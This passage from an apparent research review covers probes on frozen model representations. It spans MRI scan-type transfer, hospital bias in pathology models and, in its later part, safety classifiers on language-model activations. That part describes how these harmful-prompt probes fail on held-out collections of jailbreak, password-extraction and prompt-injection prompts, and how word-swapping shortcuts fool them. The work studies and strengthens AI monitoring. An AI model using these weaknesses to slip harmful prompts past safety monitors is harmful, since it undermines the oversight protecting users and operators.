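The datasets cover brain tumours, multiple sclerosis, stroke, epilepsy, neurodegenerative disease and healthy volunteers. Luu and Tuchinov took at most about 300 scans from each, for a total of 4,167. The probe classified each scan as one of four types: T1, T1 with an injected contrast agent, T2 or FLAIR. These types come from different MRI pulse sequences, which make different tissues look bright.

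Scan type has little clinical interest, but it was the only content label available in every dataset. Disease labels hardly overlap between datasets, so they mostly indicate the source. Scan type is also easy to classify, which helps in interpreting failures. If a probe can classify it within every dataset, its failure on a new one can't be due to missing information.

The study compared eight frozen representations. One consisted of 26 hand-designed measurements, such as brightness percentiles and sharpness, and another came from a network with random weights. MedicalNet had learned from MRI and CT scans, SwinUNETR from CT, and BrainIAC and BrainFM from brain MRI. 3DINO and SAM-Med3D had learned from broad collections covering many organs. For each representation, Luu and Tuchinov trained a linear probe on 16 datasets and tested it on the seventeenth. These are balanced accuracies:

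| Representation | Naming the dataset (chance 0.06) | Scan type, within a dataset | Scan type, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Untrained network | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| MedicalNet | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| SwinUNETR | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| BrainIAC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| BrainFM | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 3DINO | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

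The last two columns average over the ten datasets with more than one scan type. A model that always answered "T1" would score 0.30 in those columns, so most of the models kept a little ability on new datasets.

The other seven datasets each contain a single scan type. Six of them contain only T1 scans, so always answering "T1" would give an average accuracy of 0.86 across the seven. 3DINO averaged 0.97 and SAM-Med3D averaged 0.85.

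### Three causes in two dimensions

A probe might fail on a new dataset for three reasons. It might have learned to use information about the source that the representation encodes. All the new dataset's scans might be shifted to a different region of the representation. Or the directions that separate scan types might differ between datasets.

An invented example with two coordinates shows how to tell these apart. Each dataset contains equal numbers of T1 and T2 scans, and all scans of the same type within a dataset have the same vector. The probe trains only on dataset A, so it calls a scan T1 if the first coordinate is positive. Centring means subtracting each dataset's own mean before training and testing.

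| Dataset | T1 | T2 | Accuracy | Accuracy after centring | Direction consistency with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 100% | 100% | – |
| B | (1, 10) | (−1, 10) | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| C | (11, 0) | (9, 0) | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| D | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The second coordinate distinguishes B from A perfectly, but this does no harm because the probe doesn't use it. Centring corrects the shift in C. D separates its two scan types as cleanly as A does, but along the second coordinate. Centring moves D's scans to (0, 1) and (0, −1), so a probe that uses only the first coordinate cannot tell them apart.

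### Encoding the source without relying on it

The real data fit the first explanation poorly. 3DINO was the best representation both for identifying the dataset and for recognising scan types in a new one. A copy of 3DINO with random weights was worse at identifying datasets (0.79), yet it scored only 0.50 on scan types in new datasets. A probe can therefore rely mainly on content even when the representation it is trained on strongly encodes the source, as with dataset B.

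These figures show that a model can transfer relatively well while keeping information about where a scan came from. They don't rule out a weaker link between encoding the source and failing on new sources, because seven of the eight representations scored between 0.91 and 0.95 on identifying the dataset, which leaves little variation to compare with transfer.

### Testing for a shift

Luu and Tuchinov tested the second explanation by centring the real datasets in two ways. The first subtracted the mean of all the scans in a dataset, which requires no labels. The second took the mean of each scan type and subtracted the average of those means, so that having many T1 scans and few T2 scans would not pull a dataset's centre towards T1. This version used the labels of the held-out dataset, so it could serve only as a diagnostic.

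Neither version changed accuracy significantly for any representation. The largest gain was 0.06, for 3DINO, and accuracy fell slightly for most of the others. The two versions gave results within 0.01 of each other.

Both versions of centring have a problem with datasets that contain only one type of scan. If all the scans are T1, centring moves the average T1 scan to zero, which in a mixed dataset is the midpoint between the types. The seven single-type datasets supply 1,599 of the 4,167 scans, so this mismatch could make it harder for the probe to learn where T1 scans lie, which could hide a benefit from removing the shifts. Using the labels doesn't help, because a dataset with one type has only one mean to subtract.

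### Measuring whether directions agree

For the third explanation, Luu and Tuchinov adapted a measure from research on how language models transfer between languages. Let *μ*(*d*, *m*) be the mean vector of scan type *m* in dataset *d*, and let *c*(*d*) be the average of these means over the types in *d*. Each type then has an offset from the centre of its own dataset:

*o*(*d*, *m*) = *μ*(*d*, *m*) − *c*(*d*)

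The direction consistency of a held-out dataset *h* is

*C*(*h*) = average over types *m* of cos( *o*(*h*, *m*), mean of *o*(*d*, *m*) over training datasets *d* )

A cosine of 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, as with the cosines between people in the EEG audit. The calculation leaves out single-type datasets because they have no offsets.

The four baselines (hand-designed measurements, the untrained network, MedicalNet and SwinUNETR) had average consistencies of 0.11 to 0.21. BrainFM reached 0.30, 3DINO 0.45 and SAM-Med3D 0.48. 3DINO's figure corresponds to an angle of 63 degrees, so the directions agree only loosely even in the best models.

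Across 110 pairs of a representation and a held-out dataset, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.60. It averaged 0.57 within each representation, so consistency also helps explain which datasets a given model fails on. The 110 pairs reuse the same ten datasets, so they are not independent. Calculating consistency also uses the test labels, so some correlation with test accuracy is unsurprising.

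A version calculated only from the training datasets avoids the second problem. Its ranking of the eight representations and three control variants had a correlation of 0.69 with their accuracy on new datasets (*p* = 0.02).

Luu and Tuchinov also built a version for a new dataset with no labels. They grouped its scans into clusters and matched each cluster to the training offset it most resembled. This version predicted which datasets a model would fail on better than two standard methods based on the probe's confidence, with an average correlation of 0.37 compared with 0.03 and 0.01. However, confidence was far better for comparing whole models, with a correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.11 for their version.

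Consistent directions are not enough for transfer. BrainIAC had a consistency of 0.46 and the random-weight copy of 3DINO had 0.44, yet both scored only 0.50 on new datasets. Luu and Tuchinov explain that the offsets in these two representations point the same way across datasets but are small compared with the spread among scans of the same type.

### What made the directions consistent

3DINO and SAM-Med3D beat the untrained network on all ten held-out datasets. BrainIAC and BrainFM did not clearly beat it, even though they were pretrained on the organ being tested, the brain. Rahbar had found no reliable benefit from pretraining in a comparison restricted to one architecture. The new result narrows that finding by showing that some kinds of pretraining do help.

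Part of 3DINO's advantage came from how its developers scaled image brightness. They map a fixed range of brightness percentiles to the interval from −1 to 1, while MedicalNet's input is scaled to a standard mean and spread. Giving MedicalNet the percentile scaling raised its accuracy on new datasets from 0.44 to 0.60, which closed more than half of its gap to 3DINO. Giving 3DINO MedicalNet's scaling lowered its accuracy from 0.72 to 0.62. Some of the disagreement between datasets therefore depends on preprocessing, which is much easier to change than pretraining.

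Luu and Tuchinov suggest that training on images from many scanners and protocols forces a model to encode image contrast in shared terms. With only two broadly trained models, this remains a hypothesis.

### CORAL and adversarial removal

When a model fails on new datasets, researchers often respond by removing the dataset signal. Luu and Tuchinov tried four methods. Two of them, INLP and LEACE, erase directions that reveal the data's source.

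Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, introduced correlation alignment, or CORAL. It makes the features of one dataset vary and correlate like those of another:

*X*\* = *X* (*C*(S) + *I*)^(−1/2) (*C*(T) + *I*)^(1/2)

Here *X* holds the features to be changed, *C*(S) is their covariance matrix, *C*(T) is the target covariance, and *I* is the identity matrix, added to keep the calculation stable. The first factor removes the correlations between features and evens out their variances. The second gives them the target correlations and variances. Sun and colleagues used this to make labelled training data resemble an unlabelled test set. Luu and Tuchinov instead gave every dataset, including the held-out one, the mean and covariance of the pooled training data.

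Adversarial removal trains a small network to alter the features while a classifier tries to name the dataset from the result. Between them sits a gradient reversal layer, which *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) defines by two rules:

*R*(*x*) = *x* in the forward direction, and d*R*/d*x* = −*I* in the backward direction

The layer passes features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. The gradient determines how each part of the network adjusts, so each training step makes the classifier better at identifying the dataset while changing the features to make that harder. A second classifier is trained to predict the content label, which pushes the network to keep content information in the features.

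The table gives the accuracy of the scan-type probe on new datasets, before and after each method:

| Representation | Before | INLP | LEACE | CORAL | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Untrained network | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| MedicalNet | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| SwinUNETR | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
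| BrainIAC | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| BrainFM | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 3DINO | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

None of the 32 combinations improved accuracy significantly. One rose by 0.02, two stayed the same and 29 fell, seven of them significantly.

About half of these combinations barely test the effect of removing the dataset signal, because INLP and adversarial training left much of it in place. In the seven network representations, a probe could still identify the dataset with an accuracy of 0.67 to 0.91 after INLP and 0.72 to 0.90 after adversarial training. LEACE and CORAL removed the signal, lowering that accuracy to at most 0.26 and 0.11, respectively.

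### Why removal took the content with it

LEACE and CORAL also removed information about scan type. Within the training datasets, accuracy on scan type fell by 0.14 to 0.24 after LEACE and by 0.26 to 0.28 after CORAL. Removing 15 random directions, the same number as LEACE removed, lowered accuracy by at most 0.05, but random directions are an easy baseline to beat, as in Rahbar's segmentation test.

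Luu and Tuchinov attribute the loss to disagreement between directions. Datasets A and D in the example show how this can happen. A linear probe trained on both together can classify every scan correctly. The datasets' means are (0, 0) and (10, 0), so LEACE deletes the first coordinate. D's scan types remain distinct, at 1 and −1, but both of A's move to 0, and accuracy on the pooled data falls to 75%. CORAL fails for a different reason. Matching A to D's covariance shrinks A's scans from ±1 to ±0.71 on the first coordinate but leaves them on that coordinate, so a probe trained on them still can't classify D's scans.

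A second explanation, which the study does not separate from the first, is that some datasets contain only one scan type. A dataset of T1 scans and a mixed dataset have different means partly because they contain different scan types. An eraser that makes the means equal will therefore remove some of the scan-type signal, even if every dataset encodes scan type the same way. This is the problem of fixed labels again, but it is milder here because only seven of the 17 datasets contain a single scan type.

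INLP removed much more of the dataset signal from 3DINO than from the other representations. It removed 16 directions on average, compared with 3 to 9 for the others, and accuracy at naming the dataset fell from 0.95 to 0.67. Accuracy on scan type within the training datasets fell only to 0.90. That small loss is partly by design, because Luu and Tuchinov set INLP to discard any step that lowered scan-type accuracy by more than five points. But the same rule applied to the other representations, so source and content do seem easier to separate in 3DINO. Removing the dataset signal did not improve 3DINO's transfer, though.

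### Where alignment helped

Luu and Tuchinov repeated the test with the patient's sex, which ten datasets record. Accuracy on new datasets was low for every representation, between 0.51 and 0.69, where chance is 0.50. Broad pretraining helped less than it did with scan type. 3DINO scored 0.65, the same as MedicalNet and BrainFM, and SAM-Med3D scored 0.69.

For the hand-designed measurements, centring raised accuracy from 0.51 to 0.61 and CORAL raised it to 0.65, and both gains were significant. These measurements include raw brightness and voxel dimensions, which can shift for everyone in a dataset, so such a shift plausibly caused the low accuracy before correction. CORAL also raised the untrained network from 0.64 to 0.70 and BrainFM from 0.65 to 0.69, but neither gain was significant.

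Luu and Tuchinov conclude that alignment helps when datasets have shifted and fails when their directions differ. A difference in label structure could also contribute. Centring a dataset that contains only one class would move it to the midpoint between the classes, but each of the ten datasets includes both men and women.

LEACE changed accuracy on sex by at most 0.03 in either direction, whereas it had lowered accuracy on scan type by up to 0.08. Having both classes in every dataset may therefore reduce the damage from erasure, but it was not enough to produce a gain.

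Direction consistency also predicted transfer less well for sex, with a rank correlation of 0.42. SwinUNETR's consistency was −0.05, yet its probe scored 0.60 on new datasets. Luu and Tuchinov call consistency a necessary condition for transfer, but SwinUNETR's result is hard to reconcile with that claim unless the estimate is noisy.

### Pathology errors that follow the hospital

The MRI study shows that representations can encode the source of the data without causing harm, but in some pathology examples this does cause harm. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, so every slide carries traces of the laboratory that prepared it.

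*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* examined 2,000 image patches of five cancer types from five medical centres. A probe on the representations of each of ten foundation models identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy. To test whether the centre also affects diagnosis, the researchers looked at the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the most common label among its closest neighbours.

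They restricted this analysis to breast and colon cancer, for which they had patches from all five centres. When the classifier chose the wrong cancer, they checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre had no influence, 20% of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the test patch. With one model, Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. Patches from the same slide cannot explain this, because they show the correct cancer.

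The paper also proposed a robustness index, which divides the number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. Virchow2, at 1.2, was the only model to score above 1. Neighbours that share both the cancer type and the centre add equally to both numbers, which pulls the ratio towards 1 whether the model groups patches by cancer type or by centre.

A later benchmark, PathoROB, therefore counts only the neighbours that distinguish the two possibilities:

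robustness index = *SO* / (*SO* + *OS*)

*SO* is the number of neighbours with the same tissue class from another centre, and *OS* is the number with another class from the same centre. A score of 1 means that tissue class determines which patches are close together, and 0 means that the centre does. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped develop PathoROB, reported in June 2026 that all 20 models tested had weaknesses. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that their scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. BIFOLD describes one case in which a model labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue.

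### Good accuracy with the wrong neighbours

In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) found that this index can depend on a small part of the data. In Camelyon, a set of lymph-node images with and without tumours, only 10% to 46% of patches contributed to the index, depending on the model. The others had no *SO* or *OS* neighbours among the 11 counted.

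Their alternative searches outward from each patch until it has found five neighbours of each kind, and compares the average distances:

margin = (*d*(*OS*) − *d*(*SO*)) / (*d*(*OS*) + *d*(*SO*))

A positive margin means that patches of the same tissue from other hospitals are closer than patches of different tissue from the same hospital. Virchow2's median margin was 0.20, which corresponds to the different-tissue patches being 1.5 times as far away as the same-tissue patches. Hibou-L's was −0.44, which corresponds to the same-tissue patches being about 2.6 times as far away as the different-tissue patches.

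Hibou-L nevertheless distinguished tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy of 0.971. This was possible because each hospital supplied both kinds of tissue, so a tumour patch usually had other tumours from its own hospital nearby. But the margin was zero or negative for 99.3% of patches. If a hospital had supplied only normal tissue for comparison, a nearest-neighbour classifier would have labelled nearly all of its tumours as normal.

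Grisi and colleagues also created this kind of confound deliberately, by training linear probes on data in which hospital and tissue class were increasingly correlated. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.88 on hospitals in the Camelyon training data and 0.64 on new hospitals, where other differences between hospitals also affect the result.

### Readable against dominant

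Across the 20 pathology models, the more accurately a classifier could identify the hospital, the lower the margin (rank correlation −0.94). This seems to contradict the MRI result, in which the best model for identifying the dataset also transferred best.

The two studies measured different things, which probably explains most of the conflict. Grisi and colleagues identified the hospital from each patch's nearest neighbours, which works best when hospital differences dominate the distances between patches. They calculated the margin from distances in the same representation, so a strong correlation partly follows from the method. Luu and Tuchinov used a linear probe, which can find a direction that reveals the source even if that direction contributes little to the distances.

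Luu and Tuchinov also counted neighbours, and those results looked more like the ones from pathology. Among the ten nearest neighbours of a scan in MedicalNet's representation, 86% came from the same dataset and 77% had the same scan type. For 3DINO the figures were 87% and 89%. 3DINO was the only representation in which sharing a scan type was at least as common as sharing a dataset. Both models grouped scans by source about equally, but 3DINO also grouped them more strongly by content.

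### Changing the model instead of its output

Luu and Tuchinov argue that consistency across datasets depends on how a model learns its features and is hard to add afterwards. Work in pathology partly supports this. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, retrained ten models to be less sensitive to differences in staining and scanners. Their average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and their performance on three other sets of benchmarks improved overall.

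They also grouped Phikon-v2's Camelyon vectors into clusters and compared the clusters with the labels, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning, agreement with the hospital fell from 0.46 to 0.01, while agreement with the presence of a tumour rose from 0.00 to 0.67. None of the five hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning, so the model had not just learned to ignore their signatures. The older Phikon model improved much less on the same data, with its index rising from 0.011 to 0.244.

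*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reports a higher index for every model it tested, with gains of 0.048 to 0.366. The index describes only which patches are close together, so measuring diagnostic accuracy at a new hospital still requires holding hospitals out.

The evidence on correcting frozen representations is mixed. BIFOLD reports that such corrections substantially reduce hospital-driven errors without eliminating them. *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026) used a gradient reversal layer to remove hospital information from frozen pathology models. It reports that disease classification stayed the same or improved, particularly on data from outside the training hospitals. The same method did worst for 3DINO on MRI scans. Removal may therefore work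 for some tasks, but it has to be tested on held-out sources for each one.

### Why erasure helped with EEG

In Lin and colleagues' audit of EEG foundation models, removing the signal that identifies the person made it easier to tell rest from mental arithmetic, whereas removing the dataset signal never made scan type easier to identify. No study has tested why the results differ, so the explanation that follows is inferred from the two designs.

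Stronger agreement between directions is the obvious candidate, but the numbers do not support it. The EEG audit compared people in pairs and found average cosines of 0.07 to 0.15. Luu and Tuchinov compared each dataset with the average of the others, which gives higher values because averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each one. If all the vectors have the same length and every pair has cosine *c*, the cosine between one vector and the average of *n* others is

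*c*√*n* / √(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

With 29 other people, the EEG figures become 0.22 to 0.35. These are about the same as the figures for MedicalNet (0.21) and BrainFM (0.30), where removing the dataset signal brought no significant gain.

The distribution of labels is a more likely explanation. Participants in the arithmetic study all divided their time between the two states in about the same way, so equalizing their means preserved the response they shared. The MRI datasets had different mixtures of scan types, so equalizing their means removed some of the content.

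Whether people's directions agree may still matter once the labels are balanced. The EEG design for sleep deprivation was just as balanced, but people's directions did not agree, and erasure helped two of the three models much less.

The eraser in the EEG audit was also fitted on data that included the test people's recordings. Luu and Tuchinov fitted LEACE only on the training datasets, so any offset specific to the held-out dataset could remain. Repeating the MRI test on the ten mixed datasets, with equal numbers of each scan type and with the eraser fitted once with and once without the held-out dataset, would show how much each difference contributes.

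## Holding out whole prompt collections when testing language-model safety classifiers

A probe on a language model's frozen representations can flag harmful prompts before the model answers them. Researchers usually train these probes on merged public collections of prompts. Many of these collections are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a prompt's collection determines its label. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested how well such probes work on collections left out of their training data.

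### Eighteen collections and four models

Fomin merged 18 collections with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them harmful. The harmful prompts include direct requests for dangerous information, attempts to get around a model's safety training, attempts to extract a secret password, and instructions hidden in emails or other material that a user asks the model to process. The harmless ones include everyday questions and company emails. Two password collections were so similar that Fomin treated them as one, which left 17 to hold out. Six contained only harmful prompts, five contained only harmless ones, and six contained both.

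For each prompt, Fomin recorded the model's vector at the last token of the user's message (a token is a word or part of a word). In Llama-3.1-8B this vector has 4,096 numbers. The probe was a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation mixed all the collections, while leave-one-source-out validation trained on 16 and tested on the seventeenth. These are the AUROCs:

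| Model | Ordinary cross-validation | Collections held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The drop is between 8 and 17 points. For Gemma and Qwen, Fomin chose the layer and token position with the best accuracy on held-out collections, so those held-out scores may be slightly too high.

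A classifier could get most of the way to the scores in the middle column just by identifying which collection a prompt came from. If its score for each prompt were simply the share of harmful prompts in that prompt's collection, it would have an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.97, based on the sizes Fomin gives.

### Gaps for individual collections

Six collections come with official test sets. The table gives the Llama probe's accuracy on each one. The third column gives the accuracy a classifier would get by knowing which collection a prompt came from and always predicting that collection's more common class.

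| Collection | Harmful | Knowing the collection | Official test set | Collection held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron | 0% | 100% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 60% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 70% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 63% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The gaps between the last two columns range from 1.2 to 25.4 points. These gaps are approximate because the official test sets and the held-out samples contain different prompts.

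The largest gap is in Jayavibhav, which contains both harmful and harmless prompts. Knowing that a prompt came from this collection gives only 50% accuracy, so the probe must have learned something that separates the two kinds. Much of what it learned did not apply elsewhere, because otherwise it could have learned the same thing from the other 16 collections. The closest parallel in brain decoding is the seizure detector that may have learned what a seizure looks like in each patient.

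Fomin also calculated the gap for mixed collections alone. Across five of them, the size-weighted average was 12.5 points, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2, so single-class collections can't account for the whole gap. Adding the sixth, BIPIA, which is 95% harmful, raises the average to 41.1 points. That would require a loss of about 91 points on BIPIA, but the main probe classified 63.1% of BIPIA correctly with that collection held out, so its loss was at most 37 points. The mixed-only calculation probably used a different version of the probe.

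The results also depend heavily on the model and on where the probe reads its activations. The probe caught 98.9% of one collection of instructions hidden in the output of software tools on Llama-3.1-8B, and none on Qwen-3.5-2B. On Llama, it caught 71% of another collection, hidden in emails, when it read activations at the end of the user's message, and 29% when it read the same layer a few tokens later.

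### What a held-out single-class collection can measure

Accuracy on an all-harmful held-out collection is the share of prompts that the probe flags, and on an all-harmless one it is the share that the probe lets through. Both numbers are useful, but neither is enough on its own to show that the probe can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. For example, one off-the-shelf text classifier in Fomin's comparison would look excellent on any all-harmful collection because it flagged at least 96% of every type of harmful prompt it was given, but it also flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts.

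A low detection rate is just as ambiguous. The probe flagged only 42.8% of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. It may have failed to distinguish these requests from harmless prompts, or it may have scored them higher than harmless prompts but still below the 0.5 threshold.

AUROC would separate these possibilities, but it needs examples of both classes. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, therefore compared each collection's harmful prompts with one shared pool of harmless ones. On the same Llama model, a similar probe had an AUROC of 0.809 for HarmBench, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen HarmBench prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one about 81% of the time. Much of the poor accuracy therefore probably came from the threshold. In Fomin's data, the best threshold for a collection ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Good ranking is thus of limited help to someone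 running a filter, who has to set a threshold before seeing the next kind of prompt.

A classifier can also score well on a held-out collection because a similar one is in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. Holding out each in turn gave an accuracy of 71.1% on the two together, while holding out both at once gave 44.6%. Fomin also found that 10.5% of prompts had an exact copy in another collection. All of these prompts were in the all-harmless collections, so some "unseen" harmless prompts were in the training data.

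### Merging scores from different probes

Eleven of the 17 collections have no AUROC of their own, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the held-out collections and calculated a single AUROC. Writing *i* for the source of a harmful prompt and *j* for the source of a harmless one, this is

pooled AUROC = Σ *w*(*i*, *j*) × P(score of a harmful prompt from *i* > score of a harmless prompt from *j*)

where *w*(*i*, *j*) is the share of all harmful–harmless pairs that come from those two collections. If *i* and *j* differ, the two scores come from different probes, one trained without *i* and the other without *j*. From the published sizes, about 98% of the pairs are of this kind.

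Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, explain that pooling assumes a given score means the same thing from every probe. Suppose one probe gives its held-out harmful prompt a 3 and its harmless prompt a 2, and another gives its own harmful prompt a 1 and its harmless prompt a 0. Each probe ranks its prompts perfectly, so the average AUROC is 1. After pooling, the second probe's harmful prompt (1) ranks below the first probe's harmless one (2), and the AUROC is 0.75.

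Holding out a single class also shifts the training data towards the other class, as leaving out one patient does. Leaving out Mosscap lowers the harmful share from 47% to 41%, and leaving out Dolly, an all-harmless collection, raises it to 52%. A probe that had learned nothing and used that share as its score would rank every Mosscap prompt below every Dolly prompt. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) measured this effect by leaving out one example at a time from random data. The pooled AUROC of a logistic regression averaged 0.23, where a fair test would give 0.5. They correct for this by also dropping a training example of the opposite class each time, to keep the class balance constant.

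Fomin gave the two classes equal total weight in training, which should prevent that effect but not other differences between the 17 probes. Ordinary cross-validation largely avoids the problem because its five probes all train on nearly the same mixture. Some of the 8- to 17-point drop may therefore come from mismatched scores rather than a weaker ability to rank prompts. Separate AUROCs for the mixed collections, which need no pooling, ranged from 0.655 for BIPIA to 0.994 for SafeGuard, so the probes did rank prompts poorly in some collections.

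The shared harmless pool doesn't fully solve the problem, because its scores still come from several probes. David and Fomin advise relying on differences between conditions instead of absolute values. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) describes an alternative in which one positive and one negative example are held out together. The same idea should work for collections. Holding out one all-harmful and one all-harmless collection at a time would take 6 × 5 = 30 probes, and the scores in each comparison would come from the same probe.

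### The retention score

Fomin next looked for the features behind the gap. Individual numbers in a model's vector are hard to interpret, because each one responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept:

features = *σ*(*Wh* + *b*)

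Here *h* is the model's vector, *W* and *b* are learned weights, and *σ* sets most of the results to zero. The autoencoder for Llama has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active on a typical token.

Fomin trained a logistic regression on these features and then ran a drop-one refit for each collection. The retention score of feature *j* is the smallest ratio of its weight after a refit to its weight in the full model:

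*r*(*j*) = min over collections *i* of *w*(*j*, without *i*) / *w*(*j*)

A feature with a full weight of 2.0 and weights of 1.9, 2.1 and 0.06 in three refits has a retention of 0.03 (0.06 divided by 2.0). One of the Llama features lost this much of its weight, 97%, when Fomin removed the Jayavibhav prompts.

Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 are shortcuts for Llama (28%) and 22 for Gemma (44%). The share depends strongly on the threshold. For Llama it is 14% with a threshold of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. It also rises with the number of features counted, from 25% of the top 20 to 43% of the top 200.

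Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on harmful prompts as on harmless ones. They would have looked like good indicators of harm to anyone who compared only these rates.

A low retention score means that a feature's weight depends on one collection. The feature may identify that collection, or the collection may hold the only examples of some real form of harm, which is the underfitting problem that Little raised about people. Two features may also carry much the same information, so that a refit moves weight from one to the other. Because the score is the minimum over all refits, low scores also become more likely as the number of collections grows.

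A high retention score doesn't prove that a feature encodes content either. If the same alarming word occurs in every harmful collection, a feature that detects that word will keep its weight whichever collection the researcher removes.

### Removing the shortcuts

Removing the 14 shortcut features barely changed the results on held-out collections, though it should have improved them if those features caused the gap. The average AUROC across the mixed collections went from 0.867 to 0.866, with small gains on some and small losses on others. Fomin suggests that other features carry the same information, and explicitly does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The experiment doesn't rule out shortcuts as the cause either, since thousands of features remained that could also reveal the collection.

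Both representations contained plenty of information about which collection a prompt came from. A linear classifier identified the collection with 96.6% accuracy from the autoencoder's features and 89.1% from Llama's final-layer vectors, compared with 14% for always guessing the largest collection.

Fomin then removed the 16 directions in Llama's vectors that best identified which collection a prompt came from. Average accuracy on held-out collections fell by 1.75 points, compared with 0.02 points for 16 random directions. The effect varied widely across collections, from a gain of 21.4 points to a loss of 34.4. The 16 directions also accounted for 9.2% of the probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for random ones. Fomin concludes that the directions for source and for harm partly overlap.

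Random directions are a lenient comparison, as in Rahbar's segmentation test. The benchmark's makeup is a bigger complication, because some collections are all harmful and others are all harmless. Any direction that separates these two groups also separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, so some overlap would appear even if the model represented source and harm independently.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and the last on Gemma. The table shows how much each one changed average accuracy on held-out collections. The original Llama probe averaged 81.8%.

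| Remedy | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training against a classifier that names the collection | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 collection directions | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of their collection's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the types of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing the two classes | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Removing the 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

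None of them gained even one point. Fomin also found no adversarial training setting that both raised average accuracy and gave similar results from run to run. Removing the dataset signal had not improved classification of MRI scan types either.

### What the failed remedies imply about cause

These experiments show that ordinary cross-validation greatly overstates how well the probes will do on a new collection, but they don't show why. The probe could be using shortcuts spread over so many features that removing a few makes no difference. The collections could also differ in what they label harmful. A request for a password is harmful only because the model has instructions to keep it secret, and an ordinary sentence in an email can be an attack because of where it appears. A probe trained on requests for dangerous information may not have learned to flag either.

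The directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts might also differ between collections, as they did between scan types in MRI. David and Fomin found this in one of three models, Gemma-4-12B, where the directions for different sources had an average cosine similarity of 0.18. In that model, a direction calculated from the other sources separated a held-out source from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.74. The same test gave 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.96 for Qwen-3.5-9B, so disagreement between directions is unlikely to be the main problem for Llama.

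When David and Fomin added a short instruction after the prompt asking Gemma to classify it, the cosine rose to 0.90 and the AUROC to about 0.93. The trained probe gained less, about 3 points on average for Gemma, 4 for Llama and 1 for Qwen. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking whether the prompt was malicious, so they do not claim that the better probe detects harm itself.

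### Phrasing and trigger words

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, looked for the shortcuts in the text. They trained probes on the final-layer vectors of seven models, using one harmless and one harmful collection at a time, so a prompt's source determined its label. Accuracy on new prompts from the same collections was above 98%, but the probes flagged at most 43% of the prompts in two unseen harmful collections, and in one case none.

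Each unseen collection contained only one class, so these figures have the ambiguity described above. The same probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of the prompts in an unseen harmless collection as harmless. They may have been classifying most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, regardless of content.

A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on new prompts from the training collections, and usually above 95%. The probes therefore had little need to detect anything deeper. To find out what they did detect, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to alter the harmful prompts in two steps:

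1. It replaced the harmful words with harmless ones and kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread.
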